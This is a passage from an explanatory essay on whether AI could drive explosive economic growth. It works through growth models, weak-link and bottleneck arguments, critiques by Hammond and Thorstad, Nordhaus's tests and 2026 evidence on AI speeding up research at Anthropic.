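Y is output, K is capital (machines of every kind, including computers and robots), and A is now the output per year from each dollar of capital. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, then K′ = sY, and capital grows at the rate

K′/K = sA

For example, if each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year and the economy reinvests 30% of output, capital grows by 10% a year, before wear and tear. With constant technology, output also grows by 10% a year, which is exponential growth but at about three times the recent world rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would have dramatic effects.

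If technology keeps improving for any reason, A rises, and so does capital's growth rate, sA. If people still do all the research and improve technology by 1.4% a year, capital growth takes about 50 years to rise from 10% to 20% a year. It keeps rising after that but never becomes infinite.

If machines do the research too, growth becomes hyperbolic. Let a fixed share of all machines work on research, so that p is proportional to K. The number of researchers now grows at the rate sA, which itself rises as technology improves. The growth rate of technology then moves towards

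A′/A = (m/(1 + b)) × sA

The right-hand side is proportional to A, so technology follows a hyperbola with a scale effect of 1, whatever the value of b. Ideas becoming harder to find slows the acceleration but can't stop it, because every improvement in technology makes the research workforce grow faster.

The next table starts with capital growth of 10% a year and sets m to 1.

| b | Output growth at the start | Years until output grows by 30% a year | Years until the singular date |
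|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 15% | 10 | 20 |
| 3.1 | 12% | 24 | 41 |
| 10 | 11% | 70 | 110 |

The third row assumes that returns diminish as steeply as they do in the modern American economy. In that case, the software loop would peter out, and the whole-economy loop would take a generation to reach explosive growth.

This result leaves out land, minerals and other resources that investment can't increase. If such resources have a weight of 0.1 in production, as in Roodman's example, b must be below 10 for growth to accelerate when m is 1. That limit is still far above most estimates of b.

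The whole-economy loop could keep output growing after AI's capabilities level off, whereas the last step of the S-curve argument holds that AI's economic effects will level off at the same time. If AI stopped improving just after it became able to do every job, companies could still build more of it, and output in the example would keep growing by 10% a year. But if AI stopped improving earlier, people would still be needed for some tasks, and the loop might never close.

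### Which links have to close

The software loop requires only automating research on AI software. The whole-economy loop also requires machines that can make chips, build and repair physical things, and supply themselves with energy.

| What machines do without people | What can then multiply | Likely path of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI software | AI researchers per chip | Software accelerates if m is above b, up to the limits of existing chips |
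| Software research, chip research and chip production | Chips as well | Computing accelerates until energy, materials or construction workers run short |
| All production, but no research | Machines of every kind | Fast growth, which speeds up only as people improve technology |
| All production and all research | Machines and technology | Hyperbolic growth until natural resources run short |

Ord recounts a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs do the research that improves the chips they run on. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But chips are the slowest part of this loop, because new ones depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Faster thinking alone doesn't speed up physical steps such as the setting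 of concrete, and shortening the cycles takes robots or other machines that can do the physical work.

Energy is a link for the same reason. Every additional chip and robot needs power. If building power stations and grid connections required human workers, the number of workers would eventually limit how fast the machines could multiply.

### What partial automation gives

Aghion, Jones and Jones also studied an economy in which machines take over tasks one at a time. In his 2021 report, Davidson explains that automating a fixed set of tasks in their model raises growth only temporarily. To sustain high growth, the economy has to keep automating new tasks or automate all of them.

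In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several linked sectors. Better software speeds up research on chips, better chips speed up research on software, and both raise output, which pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

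A simplified version with one sector gives an idea of how such a condition works. Let machines do a share f of the tasks that people now do, both in production and in research, and let ℓ be labour's present share of income. A 1% improvement in technology then eventually raises the stock of machines by 1/(ℓ(1 − f)) per cent. The extra machines do a share f of the research, so progress speeds up by mf/(ℓ(1 − f)) per cent, while harder ideas slow it down by b per cent. Growth therefore accelerates if

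mf/(ℓ(1 − f)) > b

With ℓ = 0.6, m = 1 and the economy-wide b of 3.1, machines have to take over about 65% of tasks. Bloom and colleagues estimated a b of 0.2 for chips. If all technology were as easy to improve as chips, 11% would be enough.

The full model separates these sectors, and its threshold is much closer to the second figure. If automation is equal in every sector, growth becomes explosive once machines do 13% of the tasks that people now do. Automating 8% is enough to double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research has several times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because returns in chip research have been so much better than elsewhere. In a simple simulation that continues recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

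The 13% and the six years both depend on the assumption that each task keeps the same share of spending, however cheap the automated tasks become. But in the past, when machines made some things cheap, people spent a larger share of their money on the rest. Machines have taken over far more than 13% of the work people did in 1800, yet labour still earns more than half of American income, and growth in rich countries has been steady for over a century.

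Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if machines take over new tasks fast enough to offset the drag from the tasks that remain. The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as its level on any given date. This also makes 13% a poor warning threshold for the real economy, where weak links can hold output back (*What could hold growth down even with very capable AI?*).

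### How likely did economists think it was?

Davidson's 2021 *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* noted that world output would double every two to three years if it grew by 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. The full report put the probability of such growth by 2100 at more than 10%. It multiplied a chance of over 30% that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time by a chance of over one in three that it would cause explosive growth. Davidson's own estimate of the probability was about 30%.

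The first of those two factors now looks outdated. In one survey that Davidson cited, AI researchers put the probability of full automation by 2080 at about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was worded. Chan and colleagues now expect AI to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. If capable AI were certain to arrive, Davidson's lower bound would rise from about 10% to about 33%.

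AI progress has provided less evidence about the second factor. Davidson gave a less than even chance that some bottleneck, such as the transport of materials or the time physical experiments take, would keep growth below 30%. In favour of fast growth, the report noted that China had managed about 10% a year, that people successfully run companies which grow by 30%, and that biological populations can grow faster still. The first two comparisons are weak because China was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and a growing company can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy.

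In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. They thought most were unlikely to decide the question. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was not justified. The strength of regulation, the physical limits on production and the pace of automation remained open questions.

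Experts still disagree widely about how much AI will raise economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, with people who think growth above 30% a year is plausible. In Potlogea and Ho's own model of AI and the economy, growth surged more easily than they had expected.

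### What the historical record adds

None of these equations needs data from before the twentieth century. As Davidson stresses in his report, they are mostly standard growth models with one change, which is to let machines replace workers. The estimates of m and b come from modern research, and those for AI cover only a few years. Even if every ancient population figure were worthless, the equations would still imply accelerating growth under full automation.

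But only the long record could provide an example of the loop at work in a whole economy. Without it, anyone using the equations would be extrapolating from growth of a few per cent a year to growth many times faster, with no evidence that higher output had ever led to more inventors. Kremer's evidence that larger connected populations advanced faster gives some reason to think it had. This support is weaker if growth came in a few separate jumps, each with its own cause.

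Growth has risen far above its earlier range more than once, so 30% growth is not implausible just because it is far outside past experience.

History is much less useful for predicting when explosive growth would happen. Roodman's equation overstates current growth, so Davidson built a version that starts from the actual growth of recent decades. This change alone made the predicted date about 40 years later. Neither version includes information about when machines will be able to do research, and the timing now depends on that.

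The demographic transition is also a warning, because the earlier loop broke when parents chose to have fewer children. In the AI loop, companies, voters and governments would also have to choose what share of output goes into new machines, under conditions that nobody has experienced.

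## What could hold growth down even with very capable AI?

Growth could stay modest even with very capable AI if output also depends on things AI can't quickly increase, such as physical work, experiments and power stations. These limits could delay an acceleration in growth, cap it or prevent it.

### Weak links

A weak link is a task that is hard to replace and slow to improve, so it limits output however much other tasks improve. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that machines may one day do everything people can, and that growth may then accelerate, but he expects weak links to delay the large gains. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, partly because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Economists also call the weak-link idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber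 seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for how much weak links matter. Suppose tasks that account for a share s of output become infinitely productive while nothing else changes. Then

new output/old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task makes output infinite. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes

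new output/old output = 1/(1 − s)

By the same arithmetic, if one leg of a journey takes a third of the total time and becomes instantaneous, the journey takes two-thirds as long, so a traveller can make 1.5 times as many trips. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies similar reasoning to computer programs, which can become at most ten times faster if a tenth of the work can't speed up.

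Software is about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti use a share of one-third, which is half of labour's share of income. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, output would be multiplied by 1/(1 − 1/3), an increase of 50%.

| Share of output that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
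|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One-half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. Korinek, Jones and colleagues use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The gain from automating cognitive work goes from small to unlimited across that range, so any single figure for it should come with the elasticity it assumes.

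The formula also leaves out what happens to the workers AI replaces. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the gain would be 125% instead of 50%. An office worker would need time to become an electrician, so 50% is more realistic at first.

A limited gain can still bring a few years of very fast growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. American output is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and growth reaches 15% a year. They give no probability for this scenario, but it shows that weak links limit how long a burst of growth can last and don't by themselves imply slow growth in the near term.

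### Why growth falls back

The economist William Baumol described in 1967 how sectors that improve slowly come to dominate spending, an effect now known as Baumol's cost disease. When one sector improves quickly, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their money on them, so the slow sectors take a growing share. Overall growth is an average weighted by these shares, so it moves towards the rate of the slow sectors.

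Suppose an economy spends half its money on each of two kinds of work, and σ is 0.5. Productivity grows by 10% a year in one and 1% in the other. Overall growth starts at 5.5%, but falls to about 3% after 25 years and 2% after 50, even though the fast sector never slows down.

Computers have followed this pattern. *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) reports that computers' share of American output fell from about 3% to 2% over 25 years, although their number grew enormously.

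Automation counteracts the cost disease by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later growth in total factor productivity. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's list of the tasks in each sector and its judgments of when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halve the measured automation rate, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

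### What if machines take over every task?

Weak links stop limiting growth if machines can do all the work, including physical work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth then becomes explosive. If 5% of tasks always need people, output still rises several-fold, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Their examples of work that may take decades to automate include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

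Two simulations assume different speeds of automation. In the first, AI continues the trend in American business since 1950, and growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. For most of this century, that path looks the same whether or not machines eventually take over every task. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual long-run American rate, so fast growth would probably arrive later than its early dates suggest.

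In a talk in May 2026, Jones summed up the result as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" and expected the big changes to take about 30 years rather than five. He pointed out that self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 contest for them.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links, but the two groups also disagree about robots. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match typical human workers at general physical labour by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. On this view, σ hardly matters once none of the weak links are human.

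That is correct about the model, but the date is much less certain. Bayesian Investor partly infers the date from METR's measurements of AI on computer tasks, which provide little direct evidence about wiring a building. Jones's historical trend has the opposite problem, because it comes mostly from machines that couldn't learn new jobs. So the date when general-purpose robots become cheap and reliable matters more than another year of progress on computer tasks.

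If machines eventually take over every essential task, weak links only delay explosive growth. But if some essential task always needs people, their productivity at that task caps output per person, and sustained explosive growth is impossible.

Weak links existed before 1960 too, and growth accelerated anyway. But the feedback loop in that period added people, who could farm, build, teach and invent, so the supply of labour grew for every task at once. AI without robots adds labour only to tasks that can be done on a computer, and leaves the rest to a fixed number of people.

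For that kind of AI, the last 150 years may be a better guide. Electricity, engines and the internet all automated some work without raising the growth rate of American income per person. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next one.

### Research needs more than thought

Research can also be held up by the tasks AI doesn't do. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* imagines a field in which researchers summarise papers and pipette fluids into test tubes. If AI does only the summaries, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper. They may also have to wait for a review board's approval.

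Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks, so the effect could be very different in software and in cancer treatment. If a project takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments and approvals, infinitely fast thinking only halves the total. But if better thinking also halves the time for experiments and approvals, the project takes three months, a quarter of the original time.

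Charles Jones thinks AI could help with experiments by designing them, interpreting the results and choosing what to test next. It could also design better laboratory robots. But some questions would still take years to answer, such as whether a treatment still works after five years.

AI research has a similar limit, because testing a new training method takes computing power. Let T be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimentation, both equal to 1 at the start. If they matter equally and σ is 0.5, total research effort is

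2/(1/T + 1/E)

If E stays at 1, effort can at most double, even with unlimited AI researchers. Since ideas also get harder to find, software progress would then slow.

However, more efficient software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, T and E grow together and the software loop works as before. This is plausible for tests on small models, but less so for discoveries that appear only in very large models, because training those models may keep taking most of the available chips.

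In all three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research stays "bottlenecked by physical tasks". They call this estimate a likely lower bound because it leaves out robots and some of the feedback between research and automation. Four years is also a short time for new ideas to affect the whole economy.

The need for experiments caps the speed of research as long as people must run them or the equipment is in fixed supply. Once machines can build and run laboratories, the need for experiments mainly causes delay. Inventors before 1960 also faced this obstacle. A farmer who tried a new seed had to wait for the harvest, but a larger population could try more seeds in the same season.

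### Building takes time

Even if robots can do every job, new mines, chip factories and power stations take time to build. The effect of such delays depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow. In the last section's Y = AK economy, if each investment takes τ years to start producing, the growth rate r satisfies

r = sA × e^(−rτ)

Here sA is the growth rate without any delay, and rates compound continuously. The table converts the results to ordinary annual growth rates.

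| Growth with no delay | With a 1-year delay | With a 3-year delay | With a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 24% | 18% | 10% |
| 100% | 56% | 34% | 16% |

A three-year delay barely slows an economy growing by 3% a year, but it cuts 30% growth to well below the threshold for explosive growth. Better technology can still raise the growth rate, so delays alone don't prevent an acceleration. However, a fixed minimum delay rules out a singularity, as it does in Ord's software loop.

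The comparison with earlier history fails for inputs that take years to expand. Between 1500 and 1750, world population grew at a rate that would double it in about 330 years. A ten-year project took about 3% of that time, and people had generations to open mines, plant new crops and train workers. If output grew 30% a year, it would double every 2.6 years, and the same project would take almost four doublings. Slow inputs adjusted over centuries during the long acceleration, but that does not show they can adjust within a few years.

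Energy and materials could also hold growth down, because their supply takes time to expand. Thorstad notes that better hardware depends on mining, factories, equipment and large amounts of power, and that a single slow process can delay the rest. Bayesian Investor also expects energy to become a main limit after 2030, though not one that keeps growth below 30% by 2040. The planet's limit on energy use is far above present use, so for the next few doublings the limit is how quickly people or robots can build generators and grids.

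Farming societies were short of energy until coal supplied more. Growth then sped up, but the change took generations. Limited energy and materials therefore delay growth now and will eventually cap it, at a level that depends on which resources people can reach and how efficiently they use them.

### Hammond's limits to explosive growth

Samuel Hammond raises wider economic and political objections in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). Hammond expects AI to bring an intelligence explosion and faster growth, but struggles to imagine world output growing by 30% a year for long.

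One objection is that Y = AK assumes doubling the number of machines exactly doubles output. If output rises by less, growth fades unless technology improves. Erdil and Besiroglu had already argued, in response to this kind of objection, that better technology can make up the difference. They found that growth still accelerates if doubling all the inputs that investment can increase, including AI workers, raises output by only 60%. This result assumes the returns to research that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy.

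Hammond doubts that those returns would last with an almost unlimited supply of AI researchers. If they fell far enough, growth would hit a cap. The doubt is reasonable because no one has data from such an economy, but falling returns don't necessarily cap growth. Fixed land also caused diminishing returns before 1960, and in Kremer's model better ideas more than made up for them.

Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one firm or city may not mean increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria can use its profits to get better at making pizza, but people eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help with those. As the variety of goods grows, researchers have to spread their work over more products, so a given amount of research achieves less. This rules out acceleration only if the loss outweighs the growth in research effort. General ideas, such as better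 motors or software, also help with many products at once.

A lack of demand for the extra output could also hold growth down. Hammond's example is the talk-show host Jay Leno, who owns many cars but has only 24 hours a day to drive them. If investors keep building machines and nobody wants what the machines make, profits collapse.

Limited demand looks like an eventual cap on growth, but not a reason to expect growth to stay below 30% in the first decade. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output almost 14-fold. With a constant population, average world output per person would rise from about $9,600 in 2019, in Roodman's 1990 dollars, to roughly $130,000. Many people already spend that much without running out of things to buy. This argument assumes that most people would have enough income to buy what the machines produce.

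Hammond's argument about institutions seems stronger for the near term. Hammond compares explosive growth in an already advanced economy to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds. Building at that speed would conflict with property rights, planning rules and safety reviews, and governments might choose to keep them.

Regulation holds down world growth for long only if it covers nearly every place that could grow quickly. Suppose countries with 5% of world output allow 30% growth while the rest grow by 3%. After 13 years, the permissive countries would produce more than half of world output. In practice, they might depend on other countries for chips, minerals or customers, which would give those countries some control over how fast the permissive countries grow.

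Institutions held growth back before 1960 too, and some lasted for centuries before people changed them. So regulation seems more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent one forever, but the delay could outlast everyone alive today.

Hammond expects AI to spread through the economy in a series of S-curves, which together raise growth for a while before it settles down. GDP could also leave out much of AI's effect. If people could enjoy a thousand cars in a virtual world for the price of electricity, they might buy fewer real ones. Measured output could stagnate while life changed enormously, so a low growth figure wouldn't show that AI's effects had levelled off.

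### How much evidence should an explosion need?

Thorstad argues that the claim of a long, accelerating rise in AI's abilities is extraordinary, and that its advocates haven't given strong enough evidence for it. He is criticizing the singularity hypothesis, a strong form of Good's intelligence explosion in which AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doesn't argue that this is physically impossible, and he treats claims about economic growth as separate and weaker, though still contentious.

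In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom assumes that machines had doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant research effort. But Thorstad points to Bloom and colleagues' finding that improving chips took more and more research effort.

Another philosopher, David Chalmers, cites Alan Turing, whose design ability led to the computer, whereas an average person's would have led to nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing can't show that later improvements will bring equally large gains. Early researchers could still make the easiest discoveries.

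Some of Thorstad's other reasons are less convincing. He argues that even a slow decline in research productivity adds up to a large drag over many rounds of improvement. That's true, but as in the software loop, progress still accelerates if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in ratings can reflect exponential progress. Thorstad challenged advocates to supply a measure of AI ability that grows exponentially, and METR has since published its time horizon. The growth of that measure also depends on the choice of scale, but it makes the challenge weaker than it was in 2024.

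The more lasting objection in the critique is that the data on returns to AI research cover only a few years. Even if they clearly favoured acceleration, they wouldn't show that the same returns will last while software becomes a thousand times as efficient.

Thorstad's demand for evidence limits how confident people should be in a forecast, but it wouldn't itself delay, cap or rule out growth. Garfinkel's analysis of the population figures shows that there was little clear evidence of acceleration by 1700, so a forecaster who insisted on such evidence then would have given low odds to the growth of the next two centuries. But someone who simply extended the curve in 1960 would also have been badly wrong.

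## What would show that growth is accelerating again, and what do the figures show?

If AI restarts the acceleration, a growing share of income should go to the owners of machines, and productivity should grow faster and faster. The economist William Nordhaus turned predictions like these into six tests and found that US data failed most of them. Since then, AI research has sped up, but growth in output and productivity hasn't.

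### Nordhaus's tests

By a singularity, Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, means growth above 20% a year, not infinite output. In the model behind the tests, the economy has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software, and only the second improves. Output then grows at the rate

g = α(h + sY/K) + (1 − α)n

Here h is the rate at which information capital improves, sY/K is the rate at which its quantity grows, and n is the growth rate of labour. Growth is an average of the two inputs' growth rates, weighted by capital's share of income, α.

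That share depends on how easily capital replaces labour. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, businesses spend a shrinking share on computers as computers improve, so α falls towards zero and growth sinks to n. If it is above 1, α rises towards 1 and growth keeps speeding up, though it never becomes infinite in finite time. In Nordhaus's example, labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* (Overcoming Bias) that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

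The table compares Nordhaus's results, from data up to about 2015, with the July 2026 readings in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. The lab tracks twelve American indicators, including three of Nordhaus's, and finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
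|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, about 1 | Left out, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it peaked in the 1950s | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Yes, strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Left out, could point either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes | Yes, mild to strong evidence |
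| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Left out, hard to measure |

Even the two positive results suggested that rapid growth was a long way off. Capital's share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when that share passes 80%, which would happen around 2100 if the trend continued. The other positive result, for information capital, implied a wait of more than a century.

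These dates come from extending past trends, which is a poor way to detect a change in trend. The elasticity also comes from a period when machines couldn't do most jobs, and the effect of automation can change abruptly. In Nordhaus's example, output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none.

The lab left out the capital-output ratio because accelerating growth could move it in either direction. Companies may accumulate machines before those machines raise output much, which would push the ratio up. But once machines do all the work, as in the Y = AK economy, better technology makes each machine produce more, and the ratio falls.

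An indicator can count as the lab's "strong evidence" just by continuing an old upward trend, as capital's share of income has done. For each indicator, the lab estimates how far chance could have moved the figure from its 2010 level, and counts a value in the top 5% of that range as strong evidence and one in the next 15% as mild. Of the twelve indicators, two were strong, four mild and six neutral. Chance alone should make only two or three strong or mild, so the total of six is more than expected, but the three that measure growth in output and productivity were all neutral.

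### Inside AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Claude also worked with people on more than 90% of the research, but that none of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

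AI could lead more of the research without making it much faster, so the speed of progress is a better test of the software loop. METR spent 11 weeks studying that speed at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic's progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without that help.

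The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

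Growth can speed up without being hyperbolic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several curves, including a hyperbola, by how well they predict data held back from the fit. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI ability. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models. This looks more like one jump to a faster trend than a rate that keeps rising, a distinction also disputed in world history.

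AI prices have also fallen fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman (who also modelled world output) and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. By their comparison, the price of computing power fell only about a sixth as fast, and the price of lithium batteries an eighteenth as fast.

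The price of reaching any one score falls more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. But new models keep reaching higher scores, and the prices of those scores then fall quickly too. As with aircraft speed records, many flattening curves together form a steady trend. A steady 13-fold fall is exponential, so it shows very fast improvement but not acceleration.

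### In the whole economy

In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, below the 3.7% average between 2000 and 2019. World output therefore shows no acceleration so far.

The United States is spending heavily on data centres, but this has added little to its output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom. The paper estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of that increase went on imports, which don't count as American output.

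Imported chips count in gross world product because they are part of Taiwan's or South Korea's output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so the extra spending is roughly 0.3% of the world total. It built up over about two years, so it added at most about 0.15 percentage points a year to world growth, and less if it displaced other investment.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects American AI investment of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the railway, electrification or telecommunications booms. That could raise measured growth for a while, but it wouldn't show that the feedback loop had restarted. Investors can build too much, and in Furman's simulation the gains disappear if the boom ends.

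If the loop restarts, its effects should show up in productivity. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small, and that the recent pickup in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely later.

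### Why output is a late signal

AI research can progress fast while the economy grows at an ordinary rate, because AI still does so little of the world's work. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI models also do better on benchmarks than in jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test in which six models tried real tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of AI ability, but none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

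Falling prices add little to measured output when people spend little on the product. If households spent 0.1% of GDP on AI, a 13-fold fall in its price would add about a quarter of a percentage point to growth, but only if statisticians counted the whole fall. This estimate is generous, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gains nothing from cheaper answers to physics questions. When businesses buy the AI, measured output rises only if they use it to produce more or better goods, and weak links in production can limit how much they do so.

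Even an explosive process would be hard to see in output figures at first, and it might not be clear until the acceleration was well under way. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to world growth this year, that contribution doubles every year, and everything else contributes a steady 3 points. World growth over six years would be about 3.1%, 3.2%, 3.4%, 3.8%, 4.6% and 6.2%. Growth in the fourth year would be about average for the early 2000s, and even the sixth year's would be within the range of annual growth since 1950. If AI's contribution stopped growing after the fourth year, the first four figures would be the same.

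Because of the same delay, ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against a later acceleration. It does count against forecasts that growth would be surging by now.

### What people expect

Most economists who write about AI and growth expect modest effects at first. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, draws on Charles Jones's work to argue that AI will add only modestly to growth for a decade or two. Many earlier inventions also made research easier, yet American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year.

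Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar prediction on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025. He expected growth to stay at 2% a year with AI, as it had with computers and smartphones. Patel replied that growth had accelerated before, above all in the Industrial Revolution.

History supports both Karpathy and Patel, but they draw on different periods. The steady 2% growth comes from a period when extra output no longer led to more people, and inventions still needed people to operate and improve them. Karpathy's comparison is better if AI remains that kind of tool, but Patel's becomes more relevant if AI can replace people, including researchers. Neither precedent can be used to predict when growth would accelerate.

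Interest rates roughly reflect how much growth people with money at stake expect. Someone who expects to be much richer soon has less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates before growth explodes. The Stanford lab counts real interest rates on ten-year American government bonds as mild evidence, since they are high but not far outside their historical range. Even these high rates may have little to do with AI-driven growth. Furman notes that the central bank raises rates to contain the extra demand from data centres and rising share prices, and it would do so even if AI never made anyone more productive.

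### Signs that would come earlier

Several other measurements should distinguish the two views sooner than world output can. One is whether AI research keeps speeding up as AI does more of it. If the software loop is working, METR's estimate of the speedup should rise from about two to three, four or more without a matching increase in computing power. If experiments or human judgment limit the pace, AI could lead 90% of the work while research moves about as fast as it does now. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also plans to publish how it divides its computing power, which would help outsiders tell how much progress comes from better ideas and how much from more chips.

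Spending on AI is another early sign. Nordhaus's accelerating case requires that when a product gets much cheaper, people buy so much more of it that they spend more on it in total. Computers' share of spending fell as they got cheaper, but so far AI looks different. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year while the price of a given level of performance falls steeply. But investors fund part of this, and spending on a new product usually grows quickly at first. The evidence would be stronger if AI's share of all spending were still rising once most firms used it heavily.

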